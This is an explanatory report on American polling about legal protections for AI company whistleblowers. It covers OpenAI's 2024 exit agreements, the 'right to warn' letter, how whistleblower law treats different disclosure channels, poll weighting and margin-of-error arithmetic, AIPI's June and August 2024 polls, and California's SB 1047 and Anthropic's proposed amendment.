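# Public support for legal protections for AI company whistleblowers

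## The OpenAI agreements, the "right to warn" letter and how opinion is measured

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers for disclosing wrongdoing or danger. A whistleblower may be a current or former worker, and may disclose the problem inside the organisation, to the authorities or to the public. The punishment, legally called retaliation, is usually dismissal or demotion, though in the technology industry it can also mean taking back shares. Since 2024 pollsters have asked Americans whether the law should protect employees of AI companies who disclose safety concerns. Few polls include a direct question about this, and most of those that do come from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US think tank that argues for regulating AI. The exact wording of each poll and the group surveyed therefore matter a good deal.

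The polling grew out of a quarrel over exit paperwork at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

### The exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mostly working on forecasting, and resigned in April 2024. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he had refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement when he left. Refusing meant giving up equity that he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. He wrote that he wanted to keep his "ability to criticize the company in the future", but he still could not speak freely because the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining continued to apply.

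A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a person to reveal a company's confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it rests entirely on public facts. Kokotajlo had accepted confidentiality but was unwilling to agree not to criticize the company.

On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described OpenAI's terms for departing employees in Vox. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the key passage. The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the NDA existed breached it. People who declined to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity, which they had already earned. AIWI traces the practice back to 2017. It stayed hidden because the people who knew about it had signed and could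 not mention it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in the documents, and that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then obtained internal papers that cast doubt on his account. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing the threat to equity, and that some departing employees were given only a week to decide.

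The company backed down on 23 May, telling former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) adds that OpenAI would remove the clauses from future exit paperwork and release former employees from their obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning the company had also promised not to disparage them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

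Nobody outside the company knows how many people this freed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post that Adam Scholl co-wrote, put the number of silenced former employees in the hundreds and noted that few had publicly confirmed their release. AIWI counts five who have. Anthropic also had non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements until the summer of 2024, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones.

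A company's promise binds at most that company, and the law that had allowed the agreements did not change. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that any frontier developer could still propose the same contract. A court might well refuse to enforce it against a genuine whistleblower, but the prospect of a lawsuit is enough to deter many employees from speaking, even if they would probably win.

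### The letter of 4 June 2024

Less than two weeks after the retreat, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME reported that eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of DeepMind still worked at either company. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge.

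The signers argued that AI companies know things outsiders do not about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The companies had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with anyone else. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, the signers wrote, current and former staff are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", but confidentiality agreements stop these people from talking to anyone except the company.

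They asked companies to commit to four things:

- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way of taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise;
- to support open criticism, letting staff raise concerns with any of those bodies or with the public, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected";
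- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

All four of the letter's requests were to AI companies. It contains no draft bill and no request to Congress, although most of the polling that followed has been about what the law should do.

The letter does not fully settle how to treat trade secrets. A trade secret is confidential information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect. The letter's commitment to open criticism does not cover trade secrets, but its commitment against retaliation would cover the public release of confidential information as a last resort. The signers agreed that people should avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily, and that once a proper anonymous process existed, staff should use it before going public. Where no such process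 existed, staff should remain free to go to the public. The letter gives no test for telling a confidential fact about risk from a trade secret, and the results of a safety evaluation could easily be both. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns still treats trade secrets separately. According to the company's published account, the policy allows reports to government agencies but prohibits revealing trade secrets, subject to the right to make legally protected disclosures (OpenAI, 2026).

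OpenAI replied politely and in general terms. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and pointed to an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee of the board. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was more critical, complaining that the signers accused the company of recklessness without offering many details. That is a fair description of the letter, though people still under NDAs could not easily have given more.

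The letter's statement about existing law matters most for the polls. "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," the signers wrote, while many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated". An engineer who reports a crime can point to a statute, but one who reports that a lawful product might help somebody build a weapon may have no legal protection.

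Later legal work mostly supports this claim. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, draws on a survey of whistleblower laws in several jurisdictions and finds that many focus on violations of the law. But Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, disputed the claim. Courts in about 45 states, including California, recognise "public policy" exceptions to an employer's right to dismiss people, and Kohn argued that these should cover an AI developer with a valid concern about a catastrophe, whether or not anyone has broken the law. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) gives his argument.

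Kohn may be right about how a given court would rule, but an employee needs to know beforehand. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes these judge-made protections as varying widely from state to state and hard to predict even with a lawyer's help. So the signers' sentence accurately describes what an AI employee could count on in June 2024, though it overstates things a little if they meant that the law offered nothing.

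On 13 July 2024 news broke that one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had used existing law to complain to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. An SEC rule prohibits contracts that deter people from reporting securities violations to it. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' lawyers, alleges, among other violations, that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every such contract, fine the company and make it tell staff about their rights. The SEC has announced no action. The complaint also reached Senator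 Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August demanding the revised agreements, and in May 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the federal bill that later polls ask about.

### Who hears the disclosure

An employee can disclose a safety concern to her employer, to the government, or to the press and public. Suppose an engineer at a California AI company discovers that her team skipped a safety test that the company's own policy calls for before a release. She could tell her manager or the compliance office, write to a government agency, or call a reporter or post what she knows online. In 2024 the law treated these three disclosure channels very differently.

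The statute most likely to help an AI company whistleblower was section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, since most frontier developers have their headquarters in the state. Under the text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), an employer may not retaliate against an employee who gives information to a government agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with the power to investigate. She must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The list of recipients does not include journalists. The section also does not apply to actions employers take against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets.

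So a good deal depends on whether skipping the test broke any law, and it probably did not. Bullock and Arnold note that the United States has mostly not made safety evaluations mandatory. They also examine a more serious case than the engineer's, in which a company releases a model that its own evaluators consider dangerous and publicly misstates the test results. Even there, they call the illegality "highly uncertain" and doubt that an employee who told the government could do anything about being fired.

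If the company has assured its investors that it ran the test, the engineer may have reasonable cause to suspect securities fraud. More laws then become relevant, but her protection still depends on whom she tells. Buckley Sandler's *Supreme Court limits definition of "whistleblower"* (2018) explains that the Court ruled unanimously that year that the anti-retaliation section of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so telling the boss is not enough. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers reports of fraud made internally, to federal agencies or to Congress, but only at public companies, and OpenAI was not one. When employees argued that a leak to the press should also count because it may end up informing the authorities, the federal appeals court for the western states refused to adopt "such a boundless interpretation of the statute",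 according to the law firm Littler.

| The engineer tells | If skipping the test broke a law | If it was dangerous but lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Her employer | California law bars retaliation | No clear statutory protection; a court might apply a public policy exception |
| A government agency | California law bars retaliation; federal securities law may too | Much the same uncertainty |
| The press or public | Outside the main statutes | Weakest position of all |

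American law protected some workers who reported dangers that were not illegal. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point to federal employees, whom the law protects when they reasonably believe they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and to railroad workers who report hazardous conditions in good faith. Engineers at private AI companies had no equivalent protection.

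People who give the same answer to a poll may support different policies. If a pollster asks whether the law should protect AI employees who "speak out about risks", one respondent may picture a confidential call to a regulator and another a leak to a newspaper, and both can answer yes. Protecting the call would be close to what existing statutes do, extended to dangers that break no law, while protecting the leak would go well beyond that.

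### How a poll turns answers into a percentage

Much of the polling on AI uses opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys online, usually for small rewards. Other polls use probability panels, which recruit people at random, often from a list of postal addresses, so that nearly everyone has a known chance of selection. Opt-in panels are far cheaper, but anyone can join them, and some members click through surveys without reading the questions.

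Opt-in polls can be badly wrong about young adults. In December 2023, one found that 20% of adults under 30 agreed with a statement denying the Holocaust. When Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, put the statement to its own probability panel in January 2024, the figure was 3%. This is an extreme case, because so few people hold that opinion that a handful of careless answers can outnumber the sincere ones. In a broader and more representative test in the summer of 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults across three probability panels and three opt-in samples. It found that the average error of the opt-in samples was about twice that of the panels. For polls on AI whistleblowers, the Holocaust result is a reason to be wary of breakdowns by age, while the broader test is a reason not to dismiss opt-in polls altogether.

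Pollsters correct their samples by weighting. If people under 30 make up 10% of a sample and 20% of the population, each of them counts double. Pollsters do the same for sex, education, race, region and often past vote. This corrects the proportions, but pollsters must still assume that the young people who joined the panel think like those who did not. If people who enjoy online surveys are unusually worried or unusually relaxed about technology, adjusting for age will not remove that bias.

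Poll results also depend on which population is surveyed. Some polls cover all adults, others registered voters, and others likely voters, the people the pollster expects to vote in the next election. Pollsters have no standard method for identifying likely voters. Some ask people how certain they are to vote, others check records of past voting, and many combine the two. Likely voters are on average older and have more schooling than adults in general, so two polls with identical wording can produce different results because one left out people who rarely vote.

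Then there is chance. Even a perfect random sample will miss the true figure by a little, and the margin of error gives the range within which chance alone would leave the result 95% of the time:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(design effect × p(1 − p) / n)

n is the number of people who answered, and p is the share who gave a particular answer, as a fraction (0.6 for 60%). The product p(1 − p) measures how much individual answers vary, and is largest when opinion splits evenly. Dividing it by n and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true share in the population. The formula uses 1.96 because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre.

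The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance of a poll's results over a simple random sample of the same size. With no weighting it equals 1. It rises when some respondents count for more than others, because the results then depend more heavily on fewer answers. A common approximation, from the statistician Leslie Kish, is n × Σw² / (Σw)², where n is the number of respondents, w is each respondent's weight and Σ means the sum over all respondents. If half the sample has a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the design effect is 1.25, and 1,000 interviews carry about as much information as 800 unweighted ones.

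In a poll of 1,000 people who split evenly, the margin of error is 3.1 points with a design effect of 1, 3.8 points with 1.5 and 4.4 points with 2. Some pollsters leave the design effect out. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) notes that design effects can "substantially increase" the margin and that most high-quality surveys include them in the margin they report.

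The margin of error is larger for subgroups. Pollsters publish toplines, which are the overall results with the question wording, and often crosstabs, which break those results down by groups such as party or age. If that poll of 1,000 included 300 Republicans, with a design effect of 1.5, the margin for Republicans would be 6.9 points when they split evenly. With 300 Democrats as well, the margin on the gap between the parties would be 9.8 points, because both figures can be off at once. An eight-point partisan gap in such a poll could therefore be due to sampling error alone.

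Strictly, the formula applies only to random samples, but opt-in pollsters use it too. AAPOR's (2016) guidance on opt-in samples lists it among four common ways of expressing their precision. The profession has never been comfortable with the practice. NORC (2025), a research organisation at the University of Chicago, says in the methods note to one of its own surveys that there is no statistically agreed way to estimate variance from nonprobability samples. An opt-in poll's "plus or minus three points" is therefore best read as the error the poll would have if weighting had removed everything unusual about the people who signed up.

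## The first national poll, June 2024

From 1 to 5 June 2024, about a week after OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,481 voters across the United States. It found that 69% supported making it illegal for an AI company to retaliate against an employee who leaks information to the public suggesting that the company is compromising safety. Support was 75% among Democrats and 68% among Republicans. The figures come from AIPI's press release, *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, which gives the days of the survey but no year. AIPI had shared the results with POLITICO, and Robertson (2024) reported the same 69% there on 13 June in *Voters like the Senate's AI 'road map,' with an asterisk*.

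Neither account reproduces the question. AIPI's paraphrase refers to an employee whose leak suggests that the company is compromising safety, while Robertson's refers more loosely to "leakers concerned about AI safety". Neither account shows how the remaining 31% divided between opponents and people with no view.

The June poll cannot show whether the "right to warn" letter changed anyone's mind. The letter came out on 4 June, the fourth of the five days of interviewing. Some respondents answered before it was published, and the rest answered within a day or so afterwards, when most had probably not heard of it. AIPI's June release has no day-by-day results, and AIPI had no earlier figure to compare with. It had surveyed 1,089 registered voters about OpenAI on 18 May, the day after Vox described the exit agreements. *Americans Concerned About ChatGPT-4o Launch*, its release on that survey,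 reports questions about a new model and the break-up of the company's long-term safety team, but nothing about the agreements or whistleblowers.

The June questionnaire did include a different OpenAI story. Robertson reports that 76% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about a former employee's accusation that safety lapses had left OpenAI vulnerable to Chinese or North Korean espionage. The former employee was almost certainly Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of two researchers whom OpenAI had fired for alleged leaking, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The Center for AI Policy published a statement supporting him, *Influential Safety Researcher Sounds Alarm on OpenAI's Failure to Take Security Seriously* (2024), on the same day as the letter. Aschenbrenner says that he had sent the board a memo about weak security, and that the company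 told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than just warning him. The official charge was that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers.

The order of the questions may have affected the 69% figure. Anyone who had just read about a former employee warning of foreign spies would have had a very sympathetic leaker in mind when answering the question about retaliation. Robertson describes the espionage question first, but neither he nor AIPI gives the order used in the survey.

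### A question about leaks to the public

AIPI asked about disclosure to the public, which the law protects less than any other channel. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the core purpose of whistleblower law is to protect people who report their employer's crimes to the government. State laws usually require whistleblowers to have reasonable cause to believe their allegations, according to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a summary of the law. The allegations must also involve an illegal act or, in states such as New York, a serious and specific risk to public health or safety.

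AIPI's description of its proposal contains none of these conditions. The leaked information has to suggest that the company is compromising safety, but the danger does not need to be serious or specific, and the employee does not need reasonable grounds or have to go to a manager or regulator first. The letter's signers accepted that staff should begin with a proper anonymous process once one existed. Taken literally, the proposal that 69% of voters supported was broader than the protection the signers had asked companies to promise.

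Some people who knew the field well objected even to the signers' version. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, told the signers that disclosing confidential information from frontier labs "can be outright dangerous", even with good intentions, and that their proposal would let safety staff disclose whatever they saw fit. He would have accepted protection for discussing risks without confidential material. He also thought the letter endangered an informal bargain in which labs let their staff voice worries about catastrophe in public as long as they kept the company's secrets. The blogger thezvi, who reproduces Achiam's reply in *OpenAI #8* and harshly criticizes OpenAI's treatment of Aschenbrenner, considered the letter's first three requests uncontroversial. He thought the fourth, that companies should not punish staff for sharing confidential information after other processes fail, was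 "not obviously a good idea".

Nothing in either account of the poll suggests that respondents heard any of this before they answered. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) does sometimes include opposing arguments in its questions. Its *AIPI Survey*, the toplines for a poll of 1,053 people on 3 May, includes a question about banning exports of powerful AI models to US adversaries. The question first described the danger of terrorist attacks and then gave objections, including harm to American innovation and to small companies. After reading both, 64% supported the ban, 13% opposed it and 23% did not know. But the same questionnaire asked people whether they agreed that technology executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry" without giving an opposing argument, and 73% agreed.

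The AI Policy Institute's (AIPI's) usual practice does not show whether its June question about retaliation included an objection. AIPI's release on the 18 May poll mentions that respondents heard the pros and cons of one choice. A similar remark about the retaliation question would have strengthened the June result, so its absence is weak evidence that the question included no objection. By 2026, AIPI was pairing most of its policy proposals with the strongest objection to them, according to *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

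The wording may have pushed answers in both directions. "Leak" is an unflattering word for a disclosure, and OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner on a charge of leaking. A question about an employee who "reports" or "warns" might have drawn more support. But the question also described the company as retaliating and compromising safety, which few people favour, and a respondent who accepts that description has already heard most of the case for the law. The published accounts mention no second version of the question, so it is unclear which effect was larger.

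### How the other proposals did

The retaliation question was one of many. Much of the questionnaire came from Schumer's Senate "roadmap" for AI policy, published in May, and AIPI added its own proposals. The table shows the percentage of respondents who supported five of the proposals.

| Proposal | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make labs secure the most powerful models against theft by hostile actors | 80 | 84 | 84 | 4 |
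| Create privacy protections when AI is used | 72 | 78 | 65 | 8 |
| Regulate to prevent AI misinformation | 70 | 80 | 59 | 7 |
| Make it illegal to retaliate against employees who leak safety concerns | 69 | 75 | 68 | not reported |
| Make broadcasters disclose AI in political ads | 64 | 73 | 53 | about 11 |

Protection for leakers did about as well as privacy protections and rules against misinformation, which are much easier to like. It seems more likely that voters want AI companies restrained, and will approve most proposals that sound as if they would do that, than that they feel strongly about whistleblowers. Respondents had probably never thought about retaliation at AI companies before the survey. They did not approve everything, though. Robertson reports that 45% supported federal funding to advance AI research and 19% opposed it.

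Many respondents had no opinion. About a third were unsure about research funding, and more than a third were still unsure whether they supported the Senate roadmap after hearing what was in it. Opposition never exceeded 19% on the proposals for which the accounts give a figure, and unsure respondents usually far outnumbered opponents. If the retaliation question followed this pattern, most of the missing 31% had no view. Opposition may have been higher on that question, though, because leaking is more divisive than privacy.

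The policies in the first and fourth rows of the table can also conflict. A law to keep models safe from foreign spies depends on employees keeping secrets, and anything an employee leaks to the public also reaches foreign spies. Support was 80% for one policy and 69% for the other, so at least 49% of the sample must have supported both. A person can consistently support both, since evidence of a skipped safety test need not help anyone steal a model. But AIPI does not report asking respondents what the law should do when a leak contains both such evidence and information that would help someone steal a model.

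Republicans were much closer to Democrats on retaliation than on most other questions. Robertson found gaps of 32 points on training workers for the AI economy (73% of Democrats, 41% of Republicans) and more than 30 points on federal funding for safety tests. He adds that Democrats were consistently less likely to answer "not sure", so part of any gap in support may come from Republicans having no opinion rather than opposing the idea. AIPI's release omits independents' answers on retaliation, but their support must have been lower than either party's for the total to be 69%. If the sample was split evenly among the three groups, about 64% of independents were in favor.

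### How precise the 69% is

A simple random sample of 1,481 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. AIPI states 5.0. If it used the standard formula, the difference is the work of the design effect, and one can recover it by squaring the ratio of the two margins:

design effect ≈ (5.0 / 2.55)² ≈ 3.9

Dividing 1,481 by 3.9 gives an effective sample of about 384. Weighting cost the poll roughly three quarters of its statistical information.

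This loss is much larger than in two surveys that drew their panels at random. AP-NORC's *June 2024 METHODOLOGY* (2024) covers a poll from the same month, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.68. The other design effects below are calculated from each poll's sample size and stated margin of error.

| Poll | Interviews | Stated margin | Design effect | Effective sample |
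|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 18 May 2024 | 1,089 | ±5.2 | 3.1 | 355 |
| AI Policy Institute, 1–5 June 2024 | 1,481 | ±5.0 | 3.9 | 384 |
| AP-NORC, June 2024 | 1,115 | ±4.0 | 1.9 | 600 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 | ±3.5 | 1.7 | 790 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±4.2 | 1.8 | 544 |

A likely reason is how AIPI weights careless respondents. Its toplines for 3 May list "survey engagement" as a weighting variable, along with education, gender, race and past vote, and in 2026 it gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. If AIPI did the same in June 2024, respondents who clicked through without reading counted for little, which raised the design effect. That would be a reasonable trade-off on an opt-in panel, since a smaller set of attentive answers is more useful than a larger set that includes random ones.

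AIPI also deserves some credit for publishing such a wide margin. Data for Progress, a polling firm, surveyed 1,225 likely voters on web panels later the same month and stated a margin of ±3 points, which is what the formula gives for a sample of this size with no design effect. The poll looks far more precise than AIPI's at least partly because Data for Progress left out a source of error that AIPI counted.

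The loss of precision hardly matters for the headline result. With an effective sample of 384, the margin of error on the 69% figure is 4.6 points, which gives a range of about 64% to 74%. If only a minority of the public held this view, chance alone could not plausibly produce a majority that large in the poll.

The poll is good evidence that majorities in both parties supported the proposal, but very little evidence that Democrats supported it more. AIPI's release does not give the number of Democrats and Republicans. If each made up 35% of the sample, there were about 518 interviews per party, equivalent to 134 after the design effect, and the margin of error on the seven-point gap between the parties is nearly 11 points. On that assumption, the range for Republican support runs from about 60% to 76%, and Democrats could have been anywhere from 18 points more supportive than Republicans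 to 4 points less. Ignoring the design effect would cut the margin on the gap to 5.5 points and make the gap look statistically significant.

### AIPI's interest in the result

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) wanted a particular answer, and it is open about that. Daniel Colson founded it to advocate oversight of AI, with catastrophic risks as the main concern. It says its core mission is "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI and wants regulation. It aims to "both gauge and shape public opinion", to use polling to build relationships with lawmakers, and to press them to act. Robertson calls it "pro-regulation".

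AIPI chose the questions, the wording and the results to put in the press release, and such choices can favor an advocate's position even when the numbers are accurate. The June release reports that "just 30%" of voters preferred federal funding for AI research, a figure from a question that asked people to rank the Senate's priorities. When AIPI asked whether people supported such funding, 45% did, more than twice as many as opposed it. Robertson's article includes that result and the large numbers of people who were unsure, but the release omits both. Nothing suggests that AIPI treated the retaliation question this way, but a reader could not rule it out from the release alone.

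No other pollster appears to have asked a similar question between May and July 2024, about the exit agreements, the letter or retaliation in general, though that would have been the best check. The Data for Progress survey was for the advocacy group Accountable Tech, whose *Public Support for AI Consumer Protections* (2024) deals with whether Congress should fund AI innovation before it passes consumer protection laws. AIPI moved on to other subjects. Its late-June poll found that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans favoured a "careful controlled approach" to AI over a race with China, according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* (2024). Its July poll, covered in Robertson's *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024), was about Donald Trump.

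## California's SB 1047 and the dispute over poll wording, summer 2024

In August 2024, AIPI polled on whistleblower protections again, this time in California and about a specific bill. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February to prevent catastrophes from the largest AI models, those that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety and security protocol, test whether their models could cause "critical harm", and keep the ability to shut them down. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack or from a model acting largely on its own, or comparably severe harm. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

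### What the bill offered whistleblowers

The OpenAI affair helped shape the bill's whistleblower protections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its 18 June analysis with the first paragraphs of the "right to warn" letter. At the time, the bill protected employees who told the attorney general that a developer was violating the bill's requirements, and Wiener promised to expand that protection. Lawmakers had done so by August, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, argued that the protections "should not be limited to the known risks of advanced AI".

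Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, supported the bill partly because of these provisions. He told the reporters about a breach of safety procedure that he said he witnessed in 2022, when Microsoft released an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He thought the bill would have prevented the breach or led an employee to report it promptly.

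Section 22607 of the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) prohibited developers and their contractors from blocking or punishing an employee's disclosure to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was violating the bill's safety requirements or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". Employers could not use an NDA or any other term of employment to get around this prohibition. The section counted corporate officers as employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm.

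Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting process, open to their contractors' staff, and send each person who used it a monthly update.

The bill would have closed much of the gap that the letter's signers had complained about. It would have protected an engineer who told the attorney general that her company had skipped a safety test, even if no other law required the test, as long as the protocol required it or the risk was grave enough. She would still have had no protection under the section if she told a reporter. The 69% support in AIPI's national poll in June was for protecting people who leak to the public, which SB 1047 did not do.

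### Anthropic's amendment

On 23 July Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. In its letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic asked the legislature to limit the whistleblower protections to the developer's direct employees and to disclosures about false statements or a company's failure to comply with its own safety protocol (Anthropic, 2024).

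Anthropic wrote that whistleblower protections "make sense and are common in federal and state law", but that the draft was too broad and could encourage "spurious 'whistleblowing' that leaks IP or disrupts companies" for reasons with little or no connection to catastrophic risk. The company wanted the state to do much less enforcement before any harm occurred, and mainly to check that developers had a protocol, followed it and were honest about it. It thought whistleblower protections could logically help enforce those same duties. It also said the draft's language on contractors seemed to include "anything from data labelers to food vendors", which could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Its proposed changes would leave the protections in California's Labor Code unchanged.

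LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* confirms Anthropic's point that the Labor Code covers only employees. But the code would not have helped an employee who feared that a lawful product might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's plan would also have let each company decide what went into its protocol. Staff at a company with a weak protocol would have had little to report, though they arguably need protection most.

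The worry about leaked intellectual property seems overstated for disclosures that go only to two state officials. The final bill let those officials publish a complaint in the public interest, but only after removing confidential information. Anthropic may have had more cause for concern in July, since the committee's June summary mentions the power to publish but no duty to redact. Anthropic's objection about spurious reports applies better to the internal process, which staff could use to report a suspected breach of any law.

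The legislature did not adopt the change. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". In the same letter, he still listed "overly expansive whistleblower protections that are subject to abuse" among the problems lawmakers had not fixed, though he expected the burden to be manageable (Anthropic, 2024). Few other companies debated the whistleblower protections. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters about the bill, but The Markup found that the companies wrote little about whistleblowers.

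### The July poll left whistleblowers out

AIPI surveyed 1,000 California voters about the bill on 9 July. AIPI's *New Poll* reports that 59% supported it and 20% opposed it, with a margin of error of 5.2 points. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that backed the bill, published the results two weeks later, on the day Anthropic sent its letter, in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024).

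After a general question, AIPI asked about eight elements of the bill one at a time. It did not ask about the whistleblower provisions, although the bill had contained them since at least June. The table shows the percentage of respondents who supported each element.

| Element | All | Democrats | Republicans | Tech workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures against hazardous capabilities | 74 | 83 | 66 | 71 |
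| Cybersecurity, safety protocols and risk management | 73 | 83 | 66 | 77 |
| Emergency shutdown | 73 | 79 | 70 | 70 |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | 70 | 80 | 63 | 73 |
| Tests for catastrophic capabilities | 67 | 75 | 59 | 60 |
| Identity and risk checks by cloud providers | 59 | 70 | 49 | 65 |
| A public computing cloud for research | 54 | 64 | 46 | 53 |
| A new state division to oversee developers | 53 | 68 | 36 | 71 |

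These figures come from the full results. AIPI's press release mixes up some of the rows, listing 73% for testing when that was the figure for emergency shutdown. It also reports support for the bill among Democrats (71%) and independents (51%) but omits Republicans, who supported it by 44% to 33%. Many respondents did not have a firm opinion. In AIPI's *SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024), 47% wanted their state representatives to vote for the bill, 15% wanted them to vote against it, and 38% were not sure.

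AIPI put tech workers in the headline of its release because 64% of them supported the bill, compared with 58% of everyone else. AIPI does not say how many tech workers it interviewed, but the number can be estimated from the question about a new state division. Support for the division was 71% among tech workers, 51% among others and 53% overall, which is possible only if tech workers made up between 5% and 15% of the weighted sample. The poll's stated margin of error implies a design effect of about 2.8. If a tenth of the sample worked in tech, their answers carried as much information as about 36 unweighted interviews, and the margin of error on the 64% was roughly 16 points. The poll therefore cannot show whether tech workers liked the bill more than other Californians did. "Tech workers" also meant anyone in the industry, so very few of them can have worked at a company that SB 1047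 would have covered.

### The August question

AIPI surveyed another 1,000 California voters on 4 and 5 August, and this time asked about whistleblowers. In the headline of its press release, *Poll*, AIPI announced that Californians "Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes". It reported that 69% thought whistleblower protections should be broad, "covering any concerns about safety and covering contractors". Another 17% preferred narrow protections, limited to a developer's own employees and to breaches of its safety and security policy, and the remaining 14% chose neither.

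The release paraphrases the two options but does not reproduce the question, and it gives no party split for this item. Overall, 65% supported the bill as a whole (72% of Democrats, 62% of independents and 57% of Republicans) and 25% opposed it.

AIPI described the narrow option fairly well. Anthropic did want to cover only direct employees and to tie protection to the company's protocol. But the paraphrase omits that Anthropic would have covered false statements and that the Labor Code protections would have stayed in force.

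The question's main flaw was that its broad option, which covered "any concerns about safety", went further than SB 1047. To be protected under the bill, an employee who went to the state needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was violating the bill or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The legislature was still working on the 3 July version when AIPI asked its question, but The Markup's account of that version, published a week later, also ties the protection to models capable of critical harm. Respondents therefore chose between an option close to Anthropic's proposal and one broader than the bill, and AIPI counted everyone who picked the broader option as a supporter of the bill's existing provisions.

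The question also combined two issues. Neither option suited a voter who wanted to protect employees who report dangers that break no law, but who agreed with Anthropic that contractors should be excluded. The paraphrase also omits who would receive the disclosure.

AIPI says that voters supported keeping the provisions it tested "after hearing the support and opposition arguments", but the release does not include the arguments about whistleblowers. The result is much stronger if AIPI told respondents that broad protection might lead to leaks of intellectual property or to spurious complaints.

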